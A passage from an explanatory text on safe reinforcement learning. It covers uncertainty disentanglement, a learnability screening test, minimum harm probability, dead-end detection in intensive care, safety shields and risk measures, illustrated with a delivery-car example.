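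An agent's estimate of the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge should fall as it gains experience in one environment, and a builder can check this without knowing the estimate's correct value. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) reports this check for four methods in three simple control games. Only the posterior network, which bases its confidence on how densely the training data cover similar states, passed. The estimates from ensembles, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network) and deep kernel learning rose or failed to settle. The estimates from ensembles and dropout still contained some useful information, because agents that used them to choose actions learned faster than agents that used estimates of inherent uncertainty.

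### How well the estimates separate

Real data rarely come with the true amount of each kind of uncertainty, so most tests of these methods have been indirect. For *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs themselves, using random functions with known noise. This produced 312 regression tasks for which the true amounts were known. They ran 17 methods on the tasks and used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the inputs from least to most uncertain. A correlation of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation.

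The average correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for knowledge uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for inherent uncertainty, depending on the method. The two best methods used Gaussian processes, which become less certain as inputs get farther from the training data. The correlations measure only how well a method ranks inputs by uncertainty, so a method can score well while getting the amounts wrong. A builder could use a good estimate to decide which streets the car should practise on, but couldn't reliably conclude from it that, for example, 30% of the uncertainty is removable.

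Every method tracked the spread of the plausible functions more closely than it tracked its own predictor's expected error. The spread and the expected error differ by the predictor's systematic error, or bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* that bias makes methods overestimate inherent uncertainty and underestimate knowledge uncertainty. In the example of the straight line fitted to curved data, ten such lines fitted to plenty of data will nearly coincide, so the estimate of knowledge uncertainty is close to zero and the misfit is counted as noise.

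Some researchers judge how well a method separates inherent uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty by checking whether its estimates of the two are correlated. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an ensemble trained on ImageNet-1k, a large collection of labelled photographs, whose two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. In the same work, inherent estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as knowledge estimates did. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports weaker correlations from a new design on three regression datasets and treats correlations nearer zero as better separation.

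Accurate estimates of the two uncertainties can be correlated, because the true quantities sometimes are. In Wizgall and colleagues' tasks, the true inherent uncertainty and the true spread of plausible functions had a correlation of 0.42. An ordinary ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.36, which is slightly too low, while those of one tree-based method had a correlation of 1.00. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence of separation unless something else ties each estimate to its cause. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) offers some evidence of such a tie. Its method trains the two estimates through separate parameters and on separate targets. The paper reports a lower correlation on five benchmarks. It also reports that the inherent estimates followed ambiguity in the data, such as disagreement among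 human annotators, while the knowledge estimates responded more to prediction error and data availability.

Another common check is whether the knowledge estimate flags unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines, then used the knowledge estimates to pick out red ones. On the full test, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as on the tasks with known answers. But red wines are chemically so far from white ones that a simple distance measure can also pick them out. When the researchers compared only wines equally far from the training data, the agreement between the rankings disappeared, and the two best methods did little better than chance.

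*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes "epistemic collapse", in which the knowledge estimate vanishes as the network grows. A near-zero estimate from a large network may therefore result from the network's size, even if there is more to learn. Wizgall and colleagues' results come from fixed regression datasets. In reinforcement learning, the agent's changing policy keeps changing the data, so there is little reason to expect better results there.

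### A screening test before training

In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) ask whether reinforcement learning is worth trying when an engineer has an approximate model of the system and some recorded runs. Their method doesn't estimate uncertainty inside a trained network. Their baseline is model predictive control, in which a controller uses the model to simulate the next stretch of time, takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again.

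The first half of the test measures how much the model's errors matter. A fitting procedure finds a set of disturbances large enough for the model to reproduce every recorded run. The researchers then draw random disturbances from this set and simulate two controllers. The nominal controller plans as if there were no disturbances, while the oracle controller knows the whole sequence in advance. If they cost $c_{\text{nom}}$ and $c_*$ for starting state $i$ and disturbance sequence $j$, the **knowledge advantage** is

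$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n_i n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_j}\left(1-\frac{c_*^{(i,j)}}{c_{\text{nom}}^{(i,j)}}\right).$$

If $\kappa$ is near 0, even perfect foresight would hardly help, so the test stops there and the recommendation is to keep the model-based controller. If $\kappa$ is near 1, perfect foresight would remove most of the cost, but it may be impossible to acquire.

The second half therefore looks for a pattern in the model's errors. Let $y$ be a measured output, $\hat y$ the model's prediction, and $b^*$ the best prediction that anyone could make from $\zeta$, the estimated state and the action one step earlier. The residual splits into

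$$r = y-\hat y = \underbrace{(y-b^*)}_{\text{inherent}} + \underbrace{(b^*-\hat y)}_{\text{learnable}}.$$

Nobody knows $b^*$, but Schulte and colleagues prove that if the residuals are statistically independent of $\zeta$, the learnable part does not vary with $\zeta$. At most a constant error is then left to learn, and ordinary control methods can correct it.

To measure dependence they use the randomized dependence coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and can pick up nonlinear relations. On a finite sample it comes out above zero even for pure noise, so they calibrate it by permutation. They pair the residuals of one recorded run with the states and actions of another, which destroys any real link between them, and recompute the coefficient. They swap whole runs and keep the time steps aligned, because successive errors within a run may resemble one another and shuffling single moments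 would destroy that resemblance too. After 999 such re-pairings, the 50th largest value becomes the threshold $q$ for a 5% significance level. With $\tilde\rho$ for the coefficient on the real pairing, the **learnability** is

$$\rho = \max\left(0,\;\frac{\tilde\rho-q}{1-q}\right).$$

On cart-pole data with random disturbances, the raw coefficient averaged 0.097, below the threshold of 0.101, so $\rho$ was 0. Without the calibration, 0.097 might have been mistaken for a weak pattern.

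Schulte and colleagues checked the test by training agents on five simulated tasks. They tuned two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and trained each with five random seeds. The table reports results for the algorithm with the lower average cost.

| Task | κ | ρ | Recommendation | Cost, model-based controller | Cost, best learning algorithm | Seeds in which learning won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
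| Cart pole, velocity noise | 0.11 | not needed | keep the model | 101.4 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cart pole, state noise | 0.88 | 0.00 | keep the model | 88.0 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Cart pole, track force | 0.98 | 0.98 | consider learning | 104.2 | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.003 | not needed | keep the model | 1332.1 | 1345.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 0.04 | not needed | keep the model | 4.07 | 4.59 | 0 of 5 |

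The second and third rows matter most for inherent risk. In both, a controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the disturbances matter a great deal. In the state-noise version, small random errors hit the position, speed, angle and angular speed at every step. An oracle would reduce the control cost by 88%, but the next error is unrelated to anything the controller can observe, and no trained agent beat the model-based controller. In the track-force version, the cart runs on an uneven track with friction, and the model leaves out both. This force depends only on the cart's position and speed, so an agent can learn it. SAC beat the model-based controller with all five seeds, by about 8% on average.

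That 8% is far below the 98% that the oracle saved. The oracle foresees the random disturbances in the simulation, which saves more than anything an agent could learn about this track, so $\kappa$ doesn't forecast the gain from learning. A high $\rho$ doesn't guarantee a gain either. PPO failed to converge on the same task, and Schulte and colleagues claim only that a positive result means learning *may* help. They designed the test to rule tasks out. It ruled out four, taking between 3 and 10 minutes on each, while tuning and training the better algorithm took 7 to 21 times as long.

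The evidence for $\rho$ is still limited. Only the state-noise and track-force tasks reached the second half of the test, and they are at opposite ends of the scale. Most real systems will have both pattern and noise, and nobody yet knows how well an intermediate $\rho$ predicts what an agent can gain.

### Where the screening test can mislead

Noise whose size varies with the state can make $\rho$ positive even when no better average prediction is possible. If gusts are stronger on a bridge, the residuals depend on position even though nobody can predict the next gust. Schulte and colleagues reply that an agent might still learn to avoid the bridge. This is a fair defence of using $\rho$ to judge whether learning could help, but using it to judge whether the uncertainty would go away leads to the wrong conclusion in this case.

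Yes-or-no outcomes make this problem extreme. Suppose the delivery car has a perfect model of its collision probability, which is 5 in 10,000 when it drives fast and 1 in 10,000 when it drives slowly. The residual is −0.0005 after nearly every fast pass and −0.0001 after nearly every slow one. The residual is therefore almost enough to identify the speed, and the dependence coefficient, which uses ranks, would show a strong relation even though more learning could not improve the model.

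The knowledge advantage has the opposite problem with rare disasters, because it averages relative savings and no single run can contribute more than 1. A nominal car that assumed nobody would step out would always drive fast. If a collision again counts as 10,000 minutes, and an informed car refuses only the passes that would end in one, the informed car saves nearly everything on 5 passes in 10,000 and nothing on the rest. $\kappa$ is then about 0.0005, and the test would stop at its first half, even though the average loss per pass falls from 6 minutes to about 1.01, a saving of 83%. For rare harm, a builder should average the losses across runs before calculating the relative saving.

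A $\rho$ of 0 also applies only to the information in $\zeta$, which does not include things such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. When the controller cannot measure the full state, $\zeta$ contains an estimate of it, and the result is only as good as that estimate. A finite sample is also unlikely to reveal a pattern as intricate as that of rule 30.

The fitting procedure limits the size of the systems that the test can handle. On a chain of masses and springs, fitting took about 2 minutes with 2 measured outputs and 73 minutes with 8, and with 10 it exceeded the two-hour limit. Calculating $\kappa$ and $\rho$ took about a minute each, so a faster way of bounding the disturbances would let the test handle larger systems.

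### Sorting the delivery car's uncertainty

For the delivery car, the idea behind $\rho$ works better with counts than with residuals. Before training, the builder can group the logged passes by anything the car can observe, such as the day, the weather or a nearby school, and compare the number of step-outs in each group with the model's prediction. If the model predicts 1 in 1,000 on every day, 10,000 Saturday passes should contain about 10 step-outs, give or take 3. A count of 30 would mean there is something to learn about Saturdays, but a count of 12 would be inconclusive, because a sample of this size can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 1.2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000.

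Anyone who tests twenty such groupings at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. The permutation method helps here too, provided the builder reshuffles whole days instead of single passes, because passes on the same rainy afternoon are alike.

During training, the most direct check is to train the network once on half the data and once on all of it, then compare the predictions on passes that neither version has seen. If doubling the data didn't improve the predictions, doubling it again probably won't help that network much. Before attributing the remaining uncertainty to chance, the builder should repeat the comparison with a different kind of network, because more data wouldn't remove a bias that both versions share. An ensemble's estimates of uncertainty from lack of knowledge can help choose where to practise next, as long as they decrease in places the car has visited often.

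The amount of data needed depends on how many passes the company plans to make. Under a Beta belief, the knowledge share of the variance drops below 10% once $a+b$, roughly the number of passes already observed, exceeds nine times the number still to come. The company would need to observe about 90,000 passes under the same conditions if it plans 10,000 more, and about nine million if its fleet will make a million.

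## Computing the lowest probability of harm any policy can reach

Suppose the delivery car's builder has enough data to know how often people step out and how often the car stops in time at each speed. Some collisions will still happen, and their number depends on how the car drives. The **minimum harm probability**, $V_{\min}(s)$, is the smallest probability of reaching a harmful state that any policy can achieve from state $s$. A policy's **avoidable harm** is its harm probability minus this minimum. If the car has to make the trip and can only choose between its two speeds, $V_{\min}$ for one pass is 1 in 10,000. A car that drives fast collides on 5 passes in 10,000, and 4 of those 5 collisions are avoidable.

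### Working backwards along a street

On a longer trip, each action also affects what the car may face later. A recursion takes this into account:

$$V_{\min}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is harmful,}\\ 0 & \text{if the task has ended without harm,}\\ \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{\min}(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For each action, the sum is the average of $V_{\min}$ over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The best action has the lowest average. If the task has a last step, the calculation starts there and works backwards.

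In a simple example, a street has three stretches, each either calm or busy. At slow speed, the collision probability is 0.0001 on a calm stretch and 0.001 on a busy one. After a calm stretch, the next is busy with probability 0.1, and after a busy stretch, the next is always busy. Driving fast multiplies the collision probability by five and doesn't affect whether the next stretch is calm or busy, so driving slowly is the best action on every stretch.

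On the last stretch, $V_{\min}$ is simply 0.0001 or 0.001. With two stretches left and the first of them calm, it is

$$0.0001 + 0.9999 \times (0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.001) \approx 0.00029,$$

and with three left it is

$$0.0001 + 0.9999 \times (0.9 \times 0.00029 + 0.1 \times 0.002) \approx 0.00056.$$

| Stretches left | $V_{\min}$ from a calm stretch | $V_{\min}$ from a busy stretch |
|---|---|---|
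| 1 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 2.9 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 5.6 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 |

If the street were certain to stay calm for all three stretches, the probability of harm would be 3 in 10,000, so nearly half of the 5.6 in 10,000 comes from the chance that the street turns busy.

A car that drives fast on calm stretches and slowly on busy ones has a collision probability of 16.4 in 10,000, of which 10.8 are avoidable. The builder can trace the avoidable risk to single decisions. To find how much each decision adds, the builder subtracts $V_{\min}$ from the probability of harm when the chosen action is followed by the best possible driving, then multiplies the difference by the probability of reaching that decision. Driving fast adds 4.0 in 10,000 on the first stretch, 3.6 on the second and 3.2 on the third. The later figures are lower because the street may have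 turned busy by then, in which case the car drives slowly.

### Why learning cannot beat the minimum

A short proof shows that a learning agent can't do better than the best single policy, even by changing its policy from one episode to the next.

Start with one episode. The policy may remember everything that has happened so far and may choose at random. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define $V_{\min}$ over this whole class of policies. Write $V_k(s)$ for the result of the recursion with $k$ steps left. With no steps left, the harm probability is 1 in a harmful state and 0 elsewhere, which is $V_0$. Now suppose that with $k$ steps left no policy can get below $V_k$, whatever its history. With $k+1$ steps left in a harmless state $s$, a policy chooses each action $a$ with some probability $q(a)$, and its harm probability is at least

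$$\sum_a q(a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')V_k(s') \;\ge\; \min_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')V_k(s') = V_{k+1}(s),$$

because a weighted average cannot be smaller than the smallest number in it. By induction, the bound holds for any number of steps. Memory doesn't help, since the transition probabilities in an MDP depend only on the present state and action.

Now take a learner at the start of its $i$-th episode. Its data from earlier episodes and its learning rule together determine how it will respond to anything that happens in this one, including any updates it makes on the way. For the length of that episode, the learner is therefore a policy that depends on history, and its harm probability $p_i$ is at least $V_{\min}(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Adding up $N$ episodes gives

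$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harmful episodes}] = N\,V_{\min}(s_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[p_i - V_{\min}(s_0)\big].$$

The second term is the avoidable harm, the only part that learning can reduce. A car that drives fast for its first 1,000 passes and slowly for the next 9,000 can expect 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 collisions. Driving slowly from the start would have reduced this to the minimum of 1, so the other 0.4 comes from learning late. The bound applies to the average number of collisions, so a particular car may well have none.

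### What the minimum takes for granted

The proof assumes that the sensors, actions and environment stay fixed. If residents start stepping out more often because the cars have slowed down, $T$ changes and the builder has to recompute $V_{\min}$.

The sensors matter because the state must contain only what the agent can observe. Suppose the car can also stop and wait, and the builder's model includes the hidden pedestrian in the state. The action that minimises harm can then depend on her, so the car in the model waits exactly when she is about to step out, and $V_{\min}$ is zero. The real car can't follow that policy because it can't detect her.

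The calculation must also require the agent to complete its task. If the car may refuse the trip and only collisions count as harm, $V_{\min}$ is zero and every collision is avoidable. Including a third, even slower speed might also have lowered the minimum. An investigator who reads that a car came very close to the minimum should therefore ask which alternatives the calculation included.

*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) counts an unfinished task as a failure, which keeps refusal from looking like success. Refusing then always fails, while a slow pass fails 1 time in 10,000 if only a collision can stop the delivery. Otsubo objects that policies with the lowest possible failure probability can be overly conservative, and instead looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost (here, delivery time) among those whose failure probability stays below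 a limit $\epsilon$. The solution may choose at random between fixed policies. With a limit of 3 in 10,000, the delivery car could toss a coin between its two speeds and take 1.5 minutes on average, instead of the 2 minutes it takes when it always drives slowly.

### Larger problems and unknown probabilities

In a task without a last step, the recursion can have more than one solution. For example, if the car can wait at the kerb as long as it likes, waiting leads back to the same state, and the recursion for that action becomes $V = V$, which any number satisfies. The right solution is the smallest one. The builder can find it by giving every state that isn't harmful a value of 0 and applying the recursion repeatedly, so that the values rise towards $V_{\min}$.

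*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) computes the highest probability of staying safe forever, which is $1-V_{\min}$. It turns harmful states into traps that a run never leaves and gives a reward of 1 for every step in a safe state. The long-run average reward is then 1 for a run that stays safe forever and 0 for a run that ends in a trap, however late the harm came. The highest average reward that any policy can achieve therefore equals $1-V_{\min}$, and a standard linear program finds it for all states at once. The method needs a finite set of states and a known distribution of the noise. It doesn't need a discount factor, which earlier methods used to make the calculation converge. With a discount factor of 0.9 per stretch, a collision on the third stretch would count only 0.81 times as much as a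 collision on the first.

Computing $V_{\min}$ is often fast. Heck and colleagues did it in under a second for each of their test models, the largest of which had about 87,000 states. Getting the probabilities in $T$ right is harder, and any error in them carries over to the result.

An agent can also learn the minimum without a model. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, start from the set of states where the lowest achievable harm probability is at most a tolerance $\alpha$:

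$$S^*(\alpha) = \{\,s : V_{\min}(s) \le \alpha\,\}.$$

Outside this set, no policy can keep the harm probability within $\alpha$. With a tolerance of 5 in 10,000, the set for the three-stretch street contains only two states, a calm stretch with one stretch left and a calm stretch with two left. A company therefore could not guarantee this level of safety for the whole street.

Huh and Yang's algorithm begins with a baseline policy and the states where that policy is known to be safe enough. Each update must choose a policy that keeps the harm probability within $\alpha$ in all those states, so the known safe set can grow but not shrink. A cautious policy collects little data near the border of the set because it seldom goes there, so the agent explores with the most aggressive policy that the constraint permits. The guarantee assumes no approximation error, and the neural-network version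 replaces the strict constraint with a penalty.

### Repeated exposure

Even if the probability of harm in one pass is small, the probability of harm over many passes can be large. If the passes are independent and each has collision probability $p$, the probability of at least one collision in $n$ passes is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Passes | Slow car: expected collisions | Slow car: at least one | Fast car: expected collisions | Fast car: at least one |
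|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 10 | more than 99.99% | 50 | practically 100% |

To keep the chance of any collision in a million passes below 1%, the car would need a collision probability of about 1 in 100 million per pass.

The chance of at least one collision changes when passes share an unknown condition. Suppose again that the car is equally likely to work on a quiet street, where nobody steps out, or on one where people step out on 2 passes in 1,000. The expected number of collisions over 10,000 slow passes is still one, but the chance of at least one is only 43%, because the quiet street has none and the other street averages two. A company that looks only at the chance of any collision would prefer this arrangement, though the expected number of injured people is the same.

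The probability of staying safe also decays in this way when the danger varies from state to state. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, consider an agent that follows a fixed policy $\pi$ from state $x$ and write $Z_\pi(t,x)$ for the probability that it's still safe after $t$ steps. For large $t$,

$$Z_\pi(t,x) \approx c\,\phi_\pi(x)\,\gamma_\pi^{\,t},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Here $\gamma_\pi$ isn't a discount factor. It is the dominant eigenvalue of the operator that advances the safety probabilities by one step, and it gives the share of safety that survives each further step, wherever the agent started. The function $\phi_\pi$ measures how much safer one starting state is than another.

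If the calm and busy stretches went on forever, the slow car's probability of staying safe for $t$ stretches from a calm start would be

$$1.0091 \times 0.999^{\,t} - 0.0091 \times 0.89991^{\,t}.$$

For $t=3$ this is 0.99944, which agrees with the 0.00056 probability of harm from the backward calculation. After a hundred stretches the second term is close to zero, and the probability that the car is still safe falls by 0.1% of its current value per stretch, just as it would from a busy start. By then, a car that started on a calm street is only 0.9% more likely to have stayed safe than one that started on a busy street. The general formula requires one mode to decay more slowly than all the others, and Jang and colleagues also assume that the system can get from any safe state to any other. The example breaks this second assumption because a busy street never turns calm, but it's small enough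 to solve exactly.

On an endless street, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state, so $V_{\min}$ is 1 everywhere. Jang and colleagues point out that this is typical unless some policy is almost surely safe, and that a measure that is the same everywhere can't rank states. A builder who reports $V_{\min}$ should therefore say whether it covers one pass, one working day or the whole life of the car.

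Jang and colleagues first illustrated the decay on a small grid, where the agent moved in its intended direction with probability 0.6 and otherwise stayed put or slipped to another neighbouring cell. On a logarithmic scale, the safety curves from three different starting cells settled to the same slope. Jang and colleagues then trained a network to estimate $\gamma_\pi$ and a version of $\phi_\pi$ that also scores actions, and used its estimates as a constraint in four simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run without dropping a ball. In their results, they report a better balance of reward and safety than three other algorithms achieved, but in their list of contributions they claim only "comparable" results.

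They also tried the score on a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. The training data contained 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures. At each step the robot drew 50 candidate actions from a policy that imitated the demonstrations. It did best when it carried out the action with the tenth-highest safety score, which also worked better than imitating only the successful demonstrations. Always choosing the top-scoring action did worse, because that action may be unlike anything in the data. In one failed run, the score dropped when the grip became precarious, before any almonds fell. The results are encouraging for common failures, but there were only 20 trials per setting, and even a perfect record in 20 trials is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%. The score also has to be learned from examples of failure, and these are scarce for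 harms such as hitting a pedestrian.

### Dead ends

Sometimes harm becomes certain before it happens. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car so close to a pedestrian and moving so fast that it will hit her even if it brakes at once. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't yet harmful but has $V_{\min}=1$. Such a state is also commonly called a dead end. They assume that actions have no random effects and that harm follows a dead end within a limited number of steps. Under these assumptions, an agent with an accurate model can avoid every dead end by looking far enough ahead, which for a car means at least the time it takes to stop.

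Chance removes this guarantee. On the street, half of all step-outs put the fast car in a dead end, and one in ten puts the slow car in one. The slow car's $V_{\min}$ jumps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 when somebody steps out too close, and no lookahead would have shown that this was about to happen. Anyone judging the collision will learn more from the car's earlier choice of speed than from how hard it braked in the last second, because by then every action had the same result.

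The best-known application is in medicine. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for dead ends in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They gave a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The best achievable value of a treatment $a$ in state $s$, written $Q_D^*(s,a)$, is then minus the lowest probability of death after that treatment. They prove that this probability has three parts:

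$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = P_D + F_D + M_D.$$

$P_D$ is the probability that the treatment leads straight to a dead end, and $F_D$ is the probability that the patient dies at once. $M_D$ is the probability that the patient dies later through bad luck, even if every further treatment is the best possible.

From this they derive a rule for avoiding dangerous treatments, that treatment $a$ should be chosen with probability at most $1+Q_D^*(s,a)$. If at least 80% of patients would die after a treatment, it should be chosen at most 20% of the time. When the inherent risk is high, it may be impossible to follow the rule, so it is more useful for flagging treatments than for choosing one. For example, if there are only two treatments and each has a minimum death probability of 60%, each may be chosen at most 40% of the time, and the two probabilities add up to at most 80% instead of the required 100%.

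Fatemi and colleagues trained one network to estimate the risk of death and another to estimate the chance of recovery, and flagged a state only when both estimates passed a threshold. By their estimates, 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The networks detected serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before the clinicians intervened. Deep networks tend to overestimate values, which here means underestimating risk, so the method probably misses some dead ends.

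Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the whole distribution of outcomes instead of only its average, and raised the alarm based on CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes. They report warnings 10 hours earlier on average and a 20% increase in detection. Some of this follows from the definition of CVaR, which is never better than the average over all outcomes and so triggers an alarm at least as soon at the same threshold. A hospital would also need to know how many more patients the method flagged who went on to recover.

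Both medical studies rely on past records, so no alarm changed a patient's treatment. Killian and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians often act on information missing from such data. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked sicker than their measurements indicated, the drug will appear more dangerous than it is. A state may also look like a dead end because nobody in the records tried the treatment that would have worked.

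### Shields and the limits of blocking actions

A shield is a program placed between an agent and its environment that replaces any action that fails a safety check. A classical shield permits only actions that keep the probability of harm at zero. Where zero is achievable, the shield prevents every agent from causing harm and never interferes with an agent that was already safe. On the street, even slow driving carries some risk, so a shield has to enforce a limit above zero.

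A shield that only blocks single actions that raise the harm probability too much can still let the total exceed the limit, because the increases it permits add up. Suppose the limit for the three-stretch street is 10 in 10,000, and the shield allows any action that adds no more than 5 in 10,000. Driving fast on a calm stretch adds 4 in 10,000, so the shield permits it every time, and the total reaches 16.4 in 10,000. Heck and colleagues show that existing shields that permit increases up to a certain factor have the same weakness.

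They also prove that no better check can solve the problem completely. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. For example, suppose that the delivery car drives on wet and dry days equally often, that the collision probabilities are the same on both, and that the limit is 3 in 10,000 per pass, averaged over the weather.

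| Driving | Collisions per 10,000 passes | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow on all days | 1 | yes |
| Fast on wet days only | 3 | yes |
| Fast on dry days only | 3 | yes |
| Fast on all days | 5 | no |

When the car is about to drive fast on a wet day, whether that's acceptable depends on what it would do on a dry day, which today's events don't show. The shield breaks the limit if it allows fast driving in both kinds of weather, but if it blocks fast driving in either, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. The theorem applies to shields that must work for any agent and have access only to the choices made so far in the current run. A builder who can inspect the whole policy before deployment can compute its harm probability.

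Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the avoidable harm along the actual run, weighted by the probability of reaching each point, and permits everything until the total would exceed the limit minus $V_{\min}$. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the weather example it lets the car drive fast every day. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about every situation that didn't occur. It enforces the limit, but makes the car drive slowly in all weather. Saturated shields fall between these two. They enforce the limit, and permitting anything more would break it. One such shield permits fast driving only on wet days and another only on dry days. The builder has to choose between them, because the safety requirement gives no reason to prefer either.

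One way to get close to a saturated shield is to start with only the safest actions and add choices from the agent's logs one at a time, keeping each one only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The method was tested on a simulated delivery drone, with a limit of 20% and an agent that ignored safety.

| Shield | Crash probability | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
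| None | 24% | all |
| Classical | 0% | 21% |
| Limit on the increase from each action | 24% | all |
| Built up during operation | 16% | 54% |
| Built from logs beforehand | 20% | 66% |

An agent that chose actions at random on the same task gained nothing from the new shields at that limit, probably because it rarely repeated a sequence of choices that the shields had already checked.

These experiments provide little evidence about unavoidable harm, because $V_{\min}$ was zero in every test task. The theory also covers positive values, but the delivery car would have a much tighter budget than the drone. The guarantee also requires a fully known MDP. A shield that used half the true step-out rate would enforce the wrong limit with no sign of the error.

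### Lowering the minimum

More training can only bring a policy closer to $V_{\min}$, but a builder can lower $V_{\min}$ itself by changing what the car can detect, what it can do or how often it has to drive.

Suppose a new sensor reveals 60% of step-outs early enough for the slow car to stop. If it works equally well for near and distant pedestrians, the collision probability falls to 0.001 × 0.4 × 1/10, or 0.4 in 10,000. Over 10,000 passes, the chance of at least one collision drops from 63% to 33%. But the slow car already stops for nine out of ten people who step out, and if the 60% all came from that group, the sensor would prevent no collisions. A builder should ask how often the sensor detects the people the car would otherwise hit.

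New actions can lower $V_{\min}$ in the same way. Suppose that after the first of the three stretches, the car can turn into a side road and finish its trip with a collision probability of 5 in 10,000. If the street is still calm, staying on it is safer, at 2.9 in 10,000. If the street has turned busy, the side road has a quarter of the collision probability of staying. This option lowers $V_{\min}$ for the whole trip from 5.6 to 4.1 in 10,000. Extra actions and information can never raise $V_{\min}$, since the best policy can ignore them. An agent may still do worse for a while as it learns to use them.

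Exposure is often the easiest thing to change. If the company combined its deliveries so that it needed 5,000 slow passes instead of 10,000, the chance of at least one collision would fall from 63% to 39% without any new technology. Adding the sensor as well would lower it to 18%.

A lower minimum doesn't guarantee fewer collisions, because the company may use the improvement to save time. If the sensor's warnings also came early enough at high speed, the fast car would have 2 collisions in 10,000 passes. That is less than half its old rate, but twice the slow car's rate without the sensor.

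## Choosing what to optimise when harm cannot be ruled out

If the delivery car's only objective were to avoid collisions, it would refuse every trip. To be useful, it needs an objective that weighs delay against harm. Suppose the builder counts a collision as 2,000 minutes of delay. The total delay $C$ for a fast pass is then usually 1 minute, but 2,001 minutes with probability 5 in 10,000. For a slow pass it is usually 2 minutes, but 2,002 with probability 1 in 10,000, and for refusing it is always 30. A risk measure turns each distribution into one number, and the car takes the option with the lowest.

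| Objective (in minutes) | Fast | Slow | Refuse | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2.0 | 2.2 | 30 | fast |
| Expected cost plus 0.001 × variance | 4.0 | 2.6 | 30 | slow |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.001 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 30 | slow |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 21 | 6 | 30 | slow |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1,001 | 202 | 30 | refuse |
| Worst case | 2,001 | 2,002 | 30 | refuse |
| Shortest time with at most 1 collision in 10,000 passes | not allowed | 2 | 30 | slow |

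Moderate risk aversion makes the car drive slowly, and strict risk aversion makes it refuse the trip. No objective makes driving harmless. At the same slow speed, a car hits people just as often whether it is optimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) or obeying a legal limit.

### Expected cost and the worst case

The expected cost of a fast pass is 1 + 0.0005 × 2,000 = 2.0 minutes, against 2 + 0.0001 × 2,000 = 2.2 for a slow one. Over a million passes, driving fast would save the company about 200,000 minutes, even after counting the penalty for every collision. The car would also hit about 500 people instead of 100. Minimising expected cost favours speed here only because 2,000 minutes is a low penalty for an injury. With the 10,000 minutes assumed in earlier examples, the car would drive slowly.

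The worst-case objective compares policies by the most expensive run that each could produce:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{w \in \Omega_\pi} C(w),$$

where $\Omega_\pi$ is the set of runs that can occur under policy $\pi$. It suits tasks where some policy can rule out disaster, and here it selects refusal. But if the car has to make the trip, the worst case favours driving fast, at 2,001 minutes against 2,002. Both speeds can end in a collision, so the comparison depends entirely on the extra minute. The objective takes no account of the fact that a fast car is five times as likely to collide. García and Fernández also cite tests by Gaskett (2003) on a cliff-side grid, where the extreme pessimism of a worst-case learner could do more harm than good.

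One repair is to ignore outcomes that are rare enough. Value at risk, or VaR, is the cost that a run exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : P(C > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

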